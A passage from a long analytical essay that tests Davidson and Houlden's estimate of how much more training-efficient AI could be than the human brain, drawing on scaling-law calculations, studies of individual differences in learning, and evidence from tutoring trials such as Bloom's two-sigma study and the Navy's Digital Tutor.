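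In such a model, with the original rounded constants, 45% of the avoidable loss comes from limited size and 55% from limited data. Unlimited parameters would remove the 45%, so the loss from limited data could grow 1.82-fold without raising the total. Since that loss is inversely proportional to the 0.28 power of the amount of data, the model could reach the same total loss with 1.82^(1/0.28), or 8.5, times less data. The result is the same for optimally balanced models of any size.

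A finite increase in model size saves less data. Suppose a leading model has 5 trillion parameters, as Patel guesses, and trains on 100 trillion tokens. Enlarging it to 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, would reduce the data it needs to 21 trillion tokens with the refitted constants, or to 45 trillion with the original ones.

The tenfold limit doesn't apply to every model in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately train small models on much more data because small models are cheap to run. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the refitted constants imply that unlimited parameters would cut the data needed for the same loss about 180-fold. But a factor of about 25 comes from returning to the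 optimal balance of parameters and data, and only the remaining factor of seven comes from going beyond it.

Patel estimates that humans are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. This conflicts with Davidson and Houlden's calculation, which assumes that the brain is on the same curve as the models.

### Far outside the tested range

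Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that optimal scaling might be completely different for the brain. Even among language models, the best ratio of training data to parameters varies. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that models that generate text by gradually filling in or correcting a whole passage need 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's formula recommends. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding that better data lowers the ideal number of tokens per parameter.

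The brain is also far outside the range the formula was fitted to. It has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest model in the original experiments had parameters. Five of the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and were left out of the main fit because their losses were unexpectedly high. The brain has 0.00001 data points per synapse, which is 40,000 times lower than 0.4. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts larger runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse the further it extrapolates.

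Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced part of the error to the formula's assumption that size and data affect the loss separately. In experiments at Meta, increasing both together reduced the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. They therefore raised the sum of the size and data terms to a power, which was between 0.31 and 0.45 for their two main sets of training runs. With their constants for the full sets, the brain's saving grows to about 5.5 orders of magnitude, and giving an optimally balanced model unlimited parameters reduces the data it needs by only 3- to 8-fold. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements, the new formula was no more accurate than the old one.

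The calculation is therefore robust across versions of the formula, but applying any of them to a brain is much harder to justify.

### Counting data points and synapses

The choice of one data point per second is arbitrary. Counting only Patel's 200 million words would raise the saving to about a million-fold. Counting 100 billion data points, which is within his range for all the senses together, would lower it to between 5- and 12-fold for the same 6e23 FLOP. In raw bits, the brain hardly looks short of data, since one eye alone sends it about 40 bits per synapse by age eighteen, though most of these are redundant.

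The number of synapses matters nearly as much. At a billion data points, parameters beyond the first few billion barely reduce the loss, so the saving is almost proportional to the number of synapses counted. If only 1% of synapses take part in the kind of learning the formula describes, the saving drops from about 50,000-fold to about 550-fold.

A synapse might also be worth more or less than a parameter. In an interview reproduced by Digital Scholarship, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton observes that chatbots know far more in about a trillion connections than a person does in 100 trillion. He suggests that they are better at getting knowledge into their connections. An undertrained brain would also fit this observation, because it would have plenty of storage and little to put in it. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the essayist Gwern, notes that, based on many neuroscientists'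 results, each synapse seems to be worth thousands of parameters, which would make the brain even larger relative to its experience.

### A brain the size of a small language model

Taken literally, the calculation implies that a model with 250 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens, would do as well as a brain. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and often lost track of its subject within a page. The brain's total of 6e23 FLOP is also almost exactly what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, but could not have done a scientist's job.

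This comparison is awkward for the argument, but it doesn't directly refute the predicted loss. Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems better than people at predicting the next token. A person might well have the same loss as a small language model and still reason far better. If so, loss on text is a poor measure of what the brain has learned.

Defenders of the calculation could accept that brains learn more from each data point and still argue that brains have too little experience for their size, but the saving from rebalancing would be much smaller. Suppose that a brain learns as much from each data point as a language model learns from 1,000 tokens, and that a smaller brain would too. The brain's billion data points then count as a trillion, and rebalancing it saves 50- to 200-fold, depending on whether the refitted or original constants are used. If each data point counts as 100,000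 tokens, which is roughly the ratio of the words models train on to the words people encounter, the saving is only 2- to 8-fold.

The more sample-efficient the brain is, the less undertrained it can be. An estimate can't include both a 100,000-fold advantage for the brain in learning from data and a 50,000-fold gain from giving it more data. The lower part of Davidson and Houlden's range, from about 10 to a few hundred, is therefore more plausible than the top.

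The brain's energy use is another reason for doubt. By the original formula, a brain with a thousandth as many synapses would have a loss of 3.00 instead of 2.94. Evolution strongly favoured saving energy, so it seems unlikely that the other 99.9% of synapses evolved for such a small improvement. Yet size may matter less than this suggests. Gwern notes that people can lose half of the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well, and that chimpanzees, with brains less than a third the size of ours, rival some humans in ingenuity.

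### Gwern's case for very large networks

Gwern thinks the brain may learn so well because it has so little experience for its size. In his view, a network that trains on enormous amounts of text memorises fragments and learns statistical shortcuts, which work on familiar material but fail on unusual problems. A very large network with little data could find simpler and more general rules, if its training kept it from settling on a solution too early.

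Gwern takes the idea partly from experiments on "grokking", in which a small network memorises the answers to arithmetic problems and at first fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes begins to solve new problems too, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general method. Penalising large parameters makes this more likely. Gwern proposes to encourage the same change with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that repeatedly rises and falls. The large adjustments would "catapult" the network out of a poor solution, and the small ones would refine whatever it found next. Very large networks should have a greater number of smooth paths between solutions.

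Such a network would forget most of its training text, as people do, and do badly on tests of factual knowledge. Gwern suggests giving it more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly over 100 trillion, and training it on only about 100 million words of varied and carefully filtered text. He considers existing scaling laws irrelevant to this kind of training. If he is right, shrinking a brain to match its experience would remove what lets it learn from so little, and most of the saving that Davidson and Houlden calculate would disappear.

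The closest evidence gives some support to Gwern's suspicion that models with too little data do poorly at least partly because they are trained badly. In experiments on 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues found that enlarging a model stopped making it worse once they penalised large parameter values strongly enough. Their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, then needed 2.09 times less data than the best standard model.

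But the benefit from size soon ran out. The researchers' fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.47 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.43 for one with infinitely many. The infinitely large model would achieve a 2.29-fold data saving. The curve was smooth, with no sign of a sudden shift to better rules. Averaging several models helped more than enlarging one, and five 1.4-billion-parameter models together achieved a 3.75-fold saving. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) went further with an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models totaling 18 billion parameters. After training on 100 million tokens, the ensemble matched a standard model trained on a billion.

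That tenfold saving is still far short of 100,000-fold, but it is slightly more than the Chinchilla formula predicts even with unlimited parameters, so Patel's calculation does not set a limit on what better training methods can do. None of these experiments comes near the brain's ratio of parameters to data. Kim and colleagues' largest single model had 7 parameters per token, compared with the brain's 100,000 per data point.

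Gwern concedes that there has been essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters. He suggests starting with arithmetic and looking for training schedules that make errors on the hardest 0.1% of problems fall faster as models grow. The full experiment, training a 100-trillion-parameter model on 100 million words, would need a great deal of memory but relatively little computation. Each pass through the text would take about 8e22 FLOP, so a thousand passes would use about 3% of the computation in a leading training run of 2026.

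## How much people differ in learning efficiency

People's brains follow nearly the same design. Any two people's genomes are about 99.9% identical, their brains have similar numbers of synapses, and they have roughly the same number of years to learn. If one person still learns several times as fast as another, then small changes to a brain can produce large gains, and more changes of the same kind might produce a learner well beyond the best person alive. Davidson and Houlden include such changes among their ways of improving on the brain, and guess that they would raise training efficiency 3- to 10-fold.

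The argument works only if people differ a lot in how much they learn from the same experience, and if those differences come from the brain itself rather than from prior knowledge, effort or the quality of teaching.

### Hours of practice at chess

Chess is a convenient test because serious players have a rating, a number calculated from their results against other rated players. For *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) used a questionnaire to ask 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had practised with others in each year of their chess careers. The researchers used old rating lists to find when players had reached 2,200 points, the level of a master.

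The 34 players in this analysis took 11,053 hours on average to become masters. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, nearly eight times as many. The hours they spent studying alone ranged from 728 to 16,120, a factor of 22. Some other players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

Those other players don't count towards the eightfold range, which probably makes it too narrow. According to *Answering research questions without calculating the mean*, a master is 3.5 standard deviations above the average player, so the 34 were a very unusual group. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.)

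But there are also reasons to think the range is too wide. Players had to remember how they had spent their time many years earlier, and an hour of casual games at the club counted the same as an hour of hard analysis. Circumstances also mattered. About 24% of those who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with 2% of those who began later, and players who started young had higher ratings even after the researchers allowed for total practice. Having had a coach was associated with 168 extra rating points.

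Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of chess skill comes from practice. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* describes a survey of players in Buenos Aires in which practice explained only 18% of the differences in rating. Anders Ericsson, the best-known defender of practice, thought such surveys included too much that wasn't deliberate practice (effortful exercises designed to improve performance). *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* cites an analysis across many fields that counted only deliberate practice, which explained over half of the differences in performance after a correction for measurement error. The unexplained part could still include large differences in how much people gain from practice.

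In the chess data, a modest difference in skill also corresponds to a large difference in practice. In Gobet and Campitelli's fitted formula, ten times as much group practice goes with a rating 243 points higher. Players' ratings differed from what their practice and coaching predicted by a standard deviation of about 177 points. A player rated 177 points above the prediction therefore matched the rating the formula predicts for someone with about five times as much group practice. The true factor is probably lower, because errors in the hours players remembered make practice look less useful than it was.

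### Learning unfamiliar words

Chess players have had different childhoods and teachers. Zerr, Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Efficiency*, removed most of this variation by having people learn Lithuanian words, since almost none of them knew anything about the language. They showed 281 adults, recruited online, 45 words with English translations, such as *bugnas* for "drum", for four seconds each. The participants then saw each Lithuanian word alone, typed its translation, and saw the correct answer. Words they got right dropped out of later rounds, and the rounds continued until they had recalled every word once.

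The fastest learners needed 2 rounds and the slowest needed 16; the average was 8.3. The middle half of participants needed between 6 and 10. After seeing the list once, people recalled about 9 words on average, but some recalled none and one recalled 42.

The researchers left out 46 people who had not finished after 16 rounds, so the full range is wider than eightfold. But the later rounds contained only the words a person still didn't know, so someone who took 16 rounds did less than eight times as much studying as someone who took 2.

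Quick learners also remembered more on a final test, even though they had seen the words fewer times. The same was true in a second study of 92 people, who took the final test two days later. When 46 of them learned a new list about three years later, those who had been quick the first time were generally quick again (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match). The differences are therefore fairly stable, and mood or a bad night's sleep can't explain most of them. Learning efficiency, a score that combines learning speed and memory, correlated with IQ at 0.43. IQ, mental speed and scores on a standard memory test together accounted for about a third of the differences in learning efficiency.

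This is the clearest evidence that people differ in learning itself. In the second study, how often people said they used particular memory strategies didn't predict how well they did, so having learned better ways of memorising may not explain the differences. But the task is narrow, and somebody who needs twice as many rounds to learn 45 arbitrary pairs may not need twice as long to learn calculus, where each idea helps to explain the next.

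### Time to master a school unit

In 1963 the psychologist John Carroll proposed defining a student's aptitude for a subject as the time the student needs to learn it. His idea led to mastery learning, in which students move on only once they have mastered the current unit. Its supporters expected that slower students would at first need up to five times as long as faster ones.

Proponents of mastery learning expected differences in students' learning speed to shrink. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) traces the idea that all students would learn at the same rate in an ideal environment to a 1976 book by Benjamin Bloom. The paper notes that studies by Arlin in 1984 found substantial differences in learning time, and that the evidence on whether mastery learning reduced them was mixed.

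How long a pupil takes to learn something depends partly on what the pupil already knows. *Which is the stronger correlate of school learning?* (Gettinger and White, 1979) measured time to learn by counting the trials pupils needed to master single units in six school subjects. A pupil could get a low count by learning quickly or by already knowing half of the unit. Telling these apart requires a record of how each pupil improved from trial to trial.

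### The case that people learn at similar rates

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), by Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University and three colleagues, covers 1.3 million answers that nearly 7,000 students gave while using educational software. The 27 datasets came from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games, used by students from primary school to college. The software divides a subject into small skills, such as finding the area of a circle, gives students several tasks on each, and provides instruction when they make a mistake.

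The researchers fitted a model that gives each student a starting level and a learning rate, which is the improvement from each practice attempt. They measured improvement in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 50% correct to 73% adds one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%, which reflects that improving is harder when few mistakes remain.

Students' starting levels varied widely, but their learning rates varied much less. According to the Hechinger Report, stronger students began at about 75% correct and weaker ones at about 55%. Faster learners gained 2.6 percentage points per attempt, and slower ones gained 1.7. Koedinger told the site that students are "making progress at the same rates".

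*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same findings as numbers of practice attempts. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needs about 13 attempts to reach 80% correct, and one at the 75th percentile needs about 4. For students at the same percentiles of learning rate, the numbers are about 8 and 7. Koedinger and his colleagues concluded that gaps in school achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn.

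Other studies have found the same pattern. Simpson and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 American pupils learning geometry with MATHia, a tutoring program made by the researchers' employer. They used a model to estimate that, across six topics, a pupil at the 75th percentile learned only 4 to 30% faster than one at the 25th. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* examined 612,000 student interactions with a college chemistry course. Students' starting levels varied strongly, but their learning rates were nearly independent of their preparation in mathematics.

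### Objections to the result

One objection is that 2.6 is about 1.5 times 1.7, which is too big a difference to call "the same". Justin Skycak, who writes about mathematics education, argues in *Learning Rate Differences Exist* that the true gap is twofold, because gaining one point is harder for someone who already gets most answers right. His calculation gives that figure if the faster learners were also the ones who started at 75%. But the model's typical estimates, which are already in log odds, differ only about 1.2-fold between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

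His more serious objection, in *Critique of Paper*, is that students usually get some instruction before the first practice question, and the model treats everything they learn from it as prior knowledge. Suppose two students are new to a topic, and one understands far more of the opening explanation. That student might need 4 practice questions where the other needs 13, yet the model could give both the same learning rate. Some of the wide variation in starting levels may therefore come from differences in how much students learned from the instruction.

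Lee and colleagues found a problem with how the model handles long records. People usually improve quickly at first and then slow down as they approach mastery, so a straight line fitted to a student's first ten attempts is steeper than one fitted to three hundred. Some students in the data had only a handful of attempts at a skill, while others had hundreds. In one online course, 16% of the records were longer than ten attempts, but they contained 80% of the data. Many tutoring programs also let students stop once they have mastered a skill, so the long records may come disproportionately from struggling students.

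The researchers refitted the model to 20 of the datasets using only the first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting levels barely changed. In all nine datasets where they could fit short and long sequences separately, the spread in learning rates was larger for the short ones.

Keeping only the early attempts also raised the average learning rate, so the relative gap between students grew by less than 118%. If we combine the medians crudely and assume a bell curve, the student at the 75th percentile learned about 1.5 times as fast as the one at the 25th before the later attempts were dropped, and about 1.8 times as fast afterward. Lee and colleagues say that their results don't establish that students learn at very different rates, and that neither fit should be favored over the other. They also note that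 the MATHia replication used the same model on the same kind of data, so it doesn't answer their objection.

### Putting the studies on the same scale

The studies disagree much less when they use the same comparison. The eightfold ranges for chess and word pairs compare the slowest person with the fastest, so they depend on one or two unusual people. The classroom results compare the 25th percentile with the 75th. The table uses percentiles throughout. The chess figures assume a bell curve, and the last two rows use Lee and colleagues' estimates of the spread.

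| Measure | Slower learner (25th percentile) | Faster learner (75th percentile) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to reach chess master | 14,800 | 7,300 | 2.0 |
| Rounds to learn 45 word pairs | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Percentage points gained per attempt, classroom software | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Log odds gained per attempt, all attempts | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Log odds gained per attempt, first ten attempts | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.8 |

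A 1.5- to 2-fold gap in learning speed is much smaller than the threefold difference in how much practice students need because they start at different levels. But if learning speeds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest person in a thousand learns about 2.5 to 5 times as fast as the average person.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what to count. Classroom software measures improvement per attempt, so a bored student who makes half as many attempts in an hour can have the same learning rate as a keen one. The keen student will learn much more over a year, but that is weak evidence about how efficiently their brains learn. The software also does some of the learner's work by dividing the subject into small steps and correcting every mistake. A chess player has to work out why they lost a game, and people may differ more in that ability than in how quickly they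 improve at a single well-defined skill.

Small differences in learning speed can also accumulate. Someone who learns algebra a little faster starts calculus knowing more, which makes calculus easier. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to Koedinger's interpretation, and both interpretations fit the data. If Lee and colleagues are right, fairly modest differences in learning rate could produce the large differences in adult skill that make learning ability look so unequal.

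### What IQ points are worth in computation

Davidson and Houlden derive a factor of 3 to 10 from human variation. They suppose that combining the best gene variants, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They then estimate that doubling the computation in a human lifetime is equivalent to about 30 IQ points. At that rate, 100 points take 3.3 doublings, which is a factor of ten. The lower end of their range, a factor of three, corresponds to about 48 points.

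The exchange rate of 30 IQ points per doubling of computation agrees reasonably well with the learning studies. IQ scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 15, so people at the 25th and 75th percentiles are 20 points apart. That gap corresponds to a 1.6-fold difference in computation, which is close to the ratios in the table. The agreement may be partly luck, because IQ is only moderately related to learning speed in Zerr and colleagues' data.

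Brain size is another check, since a larger brain presumably does more computation over a lifetime. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls the link between brain volume and intelligence real and causal, but surprisingly small. Large brain-scan studies usually find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between volume and test scores. Volume has a standard deviation of about 10% among adults of the same sex, so people with 10% larger brains score 3 to 4.5 IQ points higher on average. At that rate, doubling brain size, which takes about seven 10% increases, would add 22 to 33 points.

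Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 30 points falls within that range, but it extrapolates a trend among ordinary brains to a brain twice the normal size. Some of the correlation may also come from factors that affect both brain size and scores, such as childhood nutrition. If so, doubling brain volume would by itself add fewer than 30 points.

A weaker link between brain size and intelligence would make the 3-to-10-fold factor larger. If doubling the brain adds only 22 points, gaining 100 points through size alone would take about 24 times as much brain. If doubling adds 33 points, it would take about 8 times as much. The small correlation therefore supports the argument from human variation. Brain volume accounts for only 4 to 9% of the variation in test scores, so most of it must have other causes. Some of those are schooling and measurement error, but according to twin studies, genes account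 for at least half of the variation in adult IQ. Brains of the same size can evidently differ a good deal in how well they work.

The 30-point figure is harder to reconcile with Davidson and Houlden's claim that the brain is severely undertrained. They base that claim on the Chinchilla formula, in which doubling the number of synapses would reduce the brain's loss by less than 0.002, out of a total of 2.94. An improvement that small would be unlikely to add 30 IQ points. If extra brain volume does make people more intelligent, the brain probably gets more use out of its synapses than the formula implies.

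IQ becomes hard to interpret this far from the average. An IQ score is a rank. A score of 130 means that a person did better than about 98% of people of the same age, not that the person is 30% more intelligent than average. On a bell curve, about one person in 75 billion would score 200. Researchers can't learn what such a person could do from the people who have taken the tests, and they have never calibrated the scale that high, so "100 IQ points" is an extrapolation.

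### Combining favourable gene variants

The physicist Stephen Hsu has argued that intelligence could rise by far more than 100 IQ points. Thousands of gene variants affect it, nearly all by a tiny amount, and everyone inherits a more or less random mixture of helpful and unhelpful ones. The number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses varies in much the same way. Its standard deviation is 50, so it nearly always falls between 4,850 and 5,150, but in principle it could be 10,000, which is 100 standard deviations above the average. If 10,000 gene variants had equal effects that added up, a person with the helpful version of every one would also be about 100 standard deviations above average.

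By this reasoning, ordinary people and geniuses differ only slightly in their share of the helpful variants. Davidson and Houlden's 100 points are less than seven standard deviations, a small part of the range possible under Hsu's argument.

The main objection is that the effects may not keep adding up. Geneticists estimate a variant's effect by comparing people with a typical mix of other variants, so the estimates apply to brains close to average. Two variants that each make neurons slightly more excitable might both help on their own but cause seizures together. A variant that raises test scores could also have a harmful side effect that stays small only while few other variants have the same one.

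Animal breeding suggests that genetic effects can keep adding up far beyond a population's original range, though with side effects. Modern meat chickens weigh more than four times as much as chickens of the same age did in the 1950s, but many have weak legs and heart problems. Body weight is also a simpler trait than intelligence, and breeders could measure it in every generation.

The additive argument gives an absurd result when extended to 100 standard deviations. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is 1,500 points, or 50 doublings of computation at Davidson and Houlden's rate. Fifty doublings is a factor of about 1e15, far more than the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude they allow for every improvement combined. Either the effects stop adding up well before 100 standard deviations, or an IQ point eventually corresponds to less computation. A gain of seven standard deviations is much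 less extreme and seems plausible, though it is untested.

### The best people and the limit

Differences between people show how far most of them are from the best learners, but not how far the best learners are from the limit. If everyone used slight variations of the same poor method, they would learn at about the same speed, but a better method could still be a thousand times faster. If a few people had already reached the limit, people might differ widely even though nobody could improve on the best of them. Koedinger's result therefore doesn't imply that human learning is near its limit, and the chess results don't imply that it is far from it.

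Variation among people is useful evidence mainly because it shows that changes to the same basic design can improve learning efficiency, but the gain is limited. Davidson and Houlden's factor of 3 to 10 is about half to one order of magnitude, a small part of their total.

The factor may be even smaller when the comparison is with experts. Davidson and Houlden want to estimate how far AI could surpass AI researchers, who are probably already quick learners. If a typical researcher has an IQ of 130, for example, an increase to 200 is only 70 points, which is worth a factor of 5 instead of 10. The factor also overlaps with another item on their list, a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. Some of the gene variants that make people learn faster presumably do so by improving that algorithm, so multiplying the two factors would count part of the gain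 twice.

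## How much better teaching speeds up human learning

Researchers can test how much teaching matters by teaching similar people in different ways and measuring how much they learn. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a learner could be 3 to 10 times as training-efficient if it studied only relevant material, because even an expert spends only a small part of life studying their subject. They allow for a further 3- to 300-fold gain from better material, since even relevant lessons and books are far from the best possible. Multiplied together, the two gains range from 9-fold to 3,000-fold. Researchers have tested the lower part of that range in hundreds of trials of tutoring and course design.

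### Effect sizes and time saved

Most teaching trials fix the length of the course and measure how much more one group learns than another. Researchers report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect size of 0.4 means the average student in the higher-scoring group would rank at about the 66th percentile of the other group. An effect size of 2 would put that student at about the 98th percentile.

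An effect size does not measure how much faster students learned. Suppose an ordinary class averages 50% on a test. If the standard deviation is 10 points, an effect size of 2 raises the average to 70%, which is 1.4 times as high. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the same effect size raises it to 90%, which is 1.8 times as high. Neither ratio measures learning speed, because the last 20 points might take longer to learn than the first 50.

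The clearest evidence of faster learning is one group reaching the same level in less time than another. Measuring time also fits Davidson and Houlden's units, since halving the hours halves the brain's computation.

Researchers sometimes convert effect sizes into years of schooling. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) equates 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations with a year's progress in reading for American pupils near the end of primary school. A year-long programme with an effect of 0.35 would therefore roughly double those pupils' progress. The conversion changes with age, and it works only for broad tests of skills that build up over years. On a test of one newly taught topic, a few weeks of good lessons can produce a very large effect size.

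### Bloom's two sigmas

The most famous result in this field is Bloom's (1984) claim, in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, that tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, or two "sigmas". His evidence came from two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who taught probability or map-making to fourth, fifth and eighth graders. They chose these subjects because the children had not studied them before.

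Anania and Burke randomly assigned children to three kinds of teaching, each with 11 lessons over three weeks. One group learned in an ordinary class of about 30. Another learned in similar classes with mastery learning, in which children took quizzes, got help with whatever they had missed, and took a second quiz. The last group had the same quizzes and corrections, but with a tutor for every one to three children. On the final test, the mastery classes scored about one standard deviation above the ordinary classes, and the tutored children scored about two above them. About 90% of the tutored children reached a level that only the top 20% of children in ordinary classes reached.

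The policy researcher Paul von Hippel re-examined the two dissertations in *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, an article in Education Next. He concluded that the effect was real but that tutoring produced only about half of it. The mastery classes gained 1.1 standard deviations without tutors. In the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored children scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first, so the corrections and retesting evidently mattered a great deal. The tutors had also received special training that the classroom teachers had not.

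The tutored children also spent more time learning. According to Burke, the corrections and extra quizzes took about an hour a week. Bloom reports that children paid attention for 65% of the time in ordinary classes and more than 90% of the time with a tutor. If a lesson lasted 45 minutes, a child in an ordinary class spent about 5.4 hours actively learning over the three weeks, and a tutored child spent about 10. A good part of the two-sigma gain may therefore come from spending nearly twice as long actively learning, rather than from learning faster.

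The blog Isegoria quotes Kurt VanLehn, who studies computer tutors, as saying that the tutored children and the mastery classes had to reach different standards before moving on, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of tutoring. VanLehn's review included only one of the six experiments in the dissertations, because the other five did not involve one-to-one tutoring. Only two studies in his review showed an effect of two standard deviations, and he thought they looked like outliers.

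Bloom's group also tried combining mastery learning with other improvements. Leyton, a student in the group, had teachers spend the first three to four hours of second-year algebra and French courses reteaching what pupils had missed the year before. These classes scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on their first test two weeks later. With mastery learning added, the gain after 10 to 12 weeks was 1.6 standard deviations. This suggests that filling gaps early makes later lessons more useful. But Bloom reported that no combination of two methods had yet exceeded two standard deviations, so the gains from separate methods can't be added together indefinitely.

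### Larger trials and smaller effects

Later reviews found smaller effects from tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, report that VanLehn's 2011 review of ten studies of human tutoring found a median effect of 0.79 standard deviations, or 0.68 without Anania's study. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan found an average effect of 0.37. Von Hippel notes that none of the 96 studies found an effect as large as two standard deviations.

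The type of test accounts for much of the disagreement. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review in which tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 on narrow tests that the researchers wrote themselves, but only 0.27 on broader standardised tests. Broad tests are more relevant to comparisons with AI because they measure whether someone has become generally better at mathematics or reading, while narrow tests cover exactly what the tutor taught.

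Computer tutors show a similar pattern. Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations and found a median effect of 0.66 standard deviations, though the result depended heavily on whether the test was local or standardised. They also cite two reviews of Cognitive Tutor, a widely used mathematics program. One put its average effect in schools at 0.12 standard deviations and the other close to zero.

More detailed guidance doesn't always help. In slides summarising his review, VanLehn (2012) compared tutoring programs by how closely they follow a student's work. Programs that responded only to final answers had an average effect size of 0.31, while those that gave feedback on each step of a solution reached 0.76, about the same as human tutors. Programs that also discussed the reasoning within each step reached only 0.40. Teaching may have diminishing returns once a learner gets prompt correction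 of each mistake.

Effects also shrink as tutoring programmes grow. Kraft and colleagues combined 265 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.42. For American programmes judged by standardised tests, the average was 0.21 for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. A Nashville programme with nearly 7,000 pupils produced modest gains in reading and none in mathematics, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size*. Kraft told The Hechinger Report that researchers need to "recalibrate" their expectations.

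Large programmes are a poor guide to the limits of human learning, because they often fail for practical reasons such as too few sessions, crowded groups and untrained tutors. Better-run programmes have larger effects. Saga Education, which worked in Chicago high schools, trained its tutors for 100 hours and gave each pair of pupils a tutor for 45 minutes a day. Its effects were 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations, two to three times the usual yearly progress in mathematics. But if these pupils also had an ordinary mathematics lesson of similar length, they spent about twice as long on the subject, and their progress per hour was only 1 to 1.5 times the usual rate.

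### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The Digital Tutor, a program that trained US Navy recruits to maintain computer systems, had some of the largest effects that researchers have reported for any course. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted recruits to gain years of expertise in 16 weeks. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how the program's developers auditioned computing experts by having them tutor a student for half an hour, and picked 24. These experts taught nearly all of a 16-week course, mostly one to one, while the developers recorded them. The developers then built software that imitated the experts' tutoring.

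The Digital Tutor gives recruits real faults to repair on the same kind of software that ships use. It tracks each recruit's attempts, asks why they took a step, and rarely gives the answer. Every recruit spends about the same time on a topic, and quick learners get harder problems instead of finishing early. Because the design aims for more learning in a fixed time, any time saved has to be estimated by comparing these recruits with other groups.

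In the final test in 2012, 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor competed against 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 experienced technicians. The technicians had worked in the fleet for 9.6 years on average, and their commanders considered them especially capable. Teams of three repaired faults for two and a half days. The Digital Tutor graduates beat the classroom graduates by 7.98 standard deviations and the technicians by 4.19. On a written test, their advantages were 3.54 and 3.11 standard deviations.

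These figures are so large partly because of how the researchers measured performance. Each group had only four repair teams, and team scores usually vary less than individual scores, which lowers the standard deviation and raises the effect size. The Digital Tutor's developers had also designed it around the fleet's problems, and the repair test used faults that ships had reported. In an earlier trial, recruits with only four weeks of Digital Tutor training scored 126 on a written test, while Navy instructors averaged 96. The test probably matched the recruits' course better than it matched the instructors' general knowledge.

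The comparison of course lengths is easier to interpret. The recruits learned more in 16 weeks than the classroom students did in 35, so they learned at least 2.2 times as fast. In a trial of a partly finished version, 20 recruits with seven weeks of training beat 20 graduates of a 19-week course, so they learned at least 2.7 times as fast. On individual repair problems, they averaged 27 points against the classroom graduates' 6. Both courses took about eight hours a day, and the classroom students had slightly higher scores on the military's entrance test. The researchers did not assign recruits to courses at random, but they don't seem to have favoured the Digital Tutor, since the 12 students from the 35-week course were the first in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam.

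The expert who was supposed to teach computer security left soon after the human-taught course began, and his replacements mostly lectured. On security, the Digital Tutor graduates did no better than the classroom students and averaged below the technicians, though with so few teams the gap with the technicians could be due to chance. This suggests that the graduates' success on other topics came from the tutoring and practice rather than from greater talent or enthusiasm.

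Fletcher and Morrison also describe Sherlock, an earlier program that taught Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic test equipment. For difficult and rare faults, 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved performance about as much as four years on the job. Four working years contain about 8,000 hours, so learning with Sherlock was 320 to 400 times faster. But a technician on the job may go months without seeing a rare fault, whereas Sherlock presents one after another. The speedup therefore reflects how little the job teaches about rare faults more than how well Sherlock explains them.

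### A statistics course in half the time

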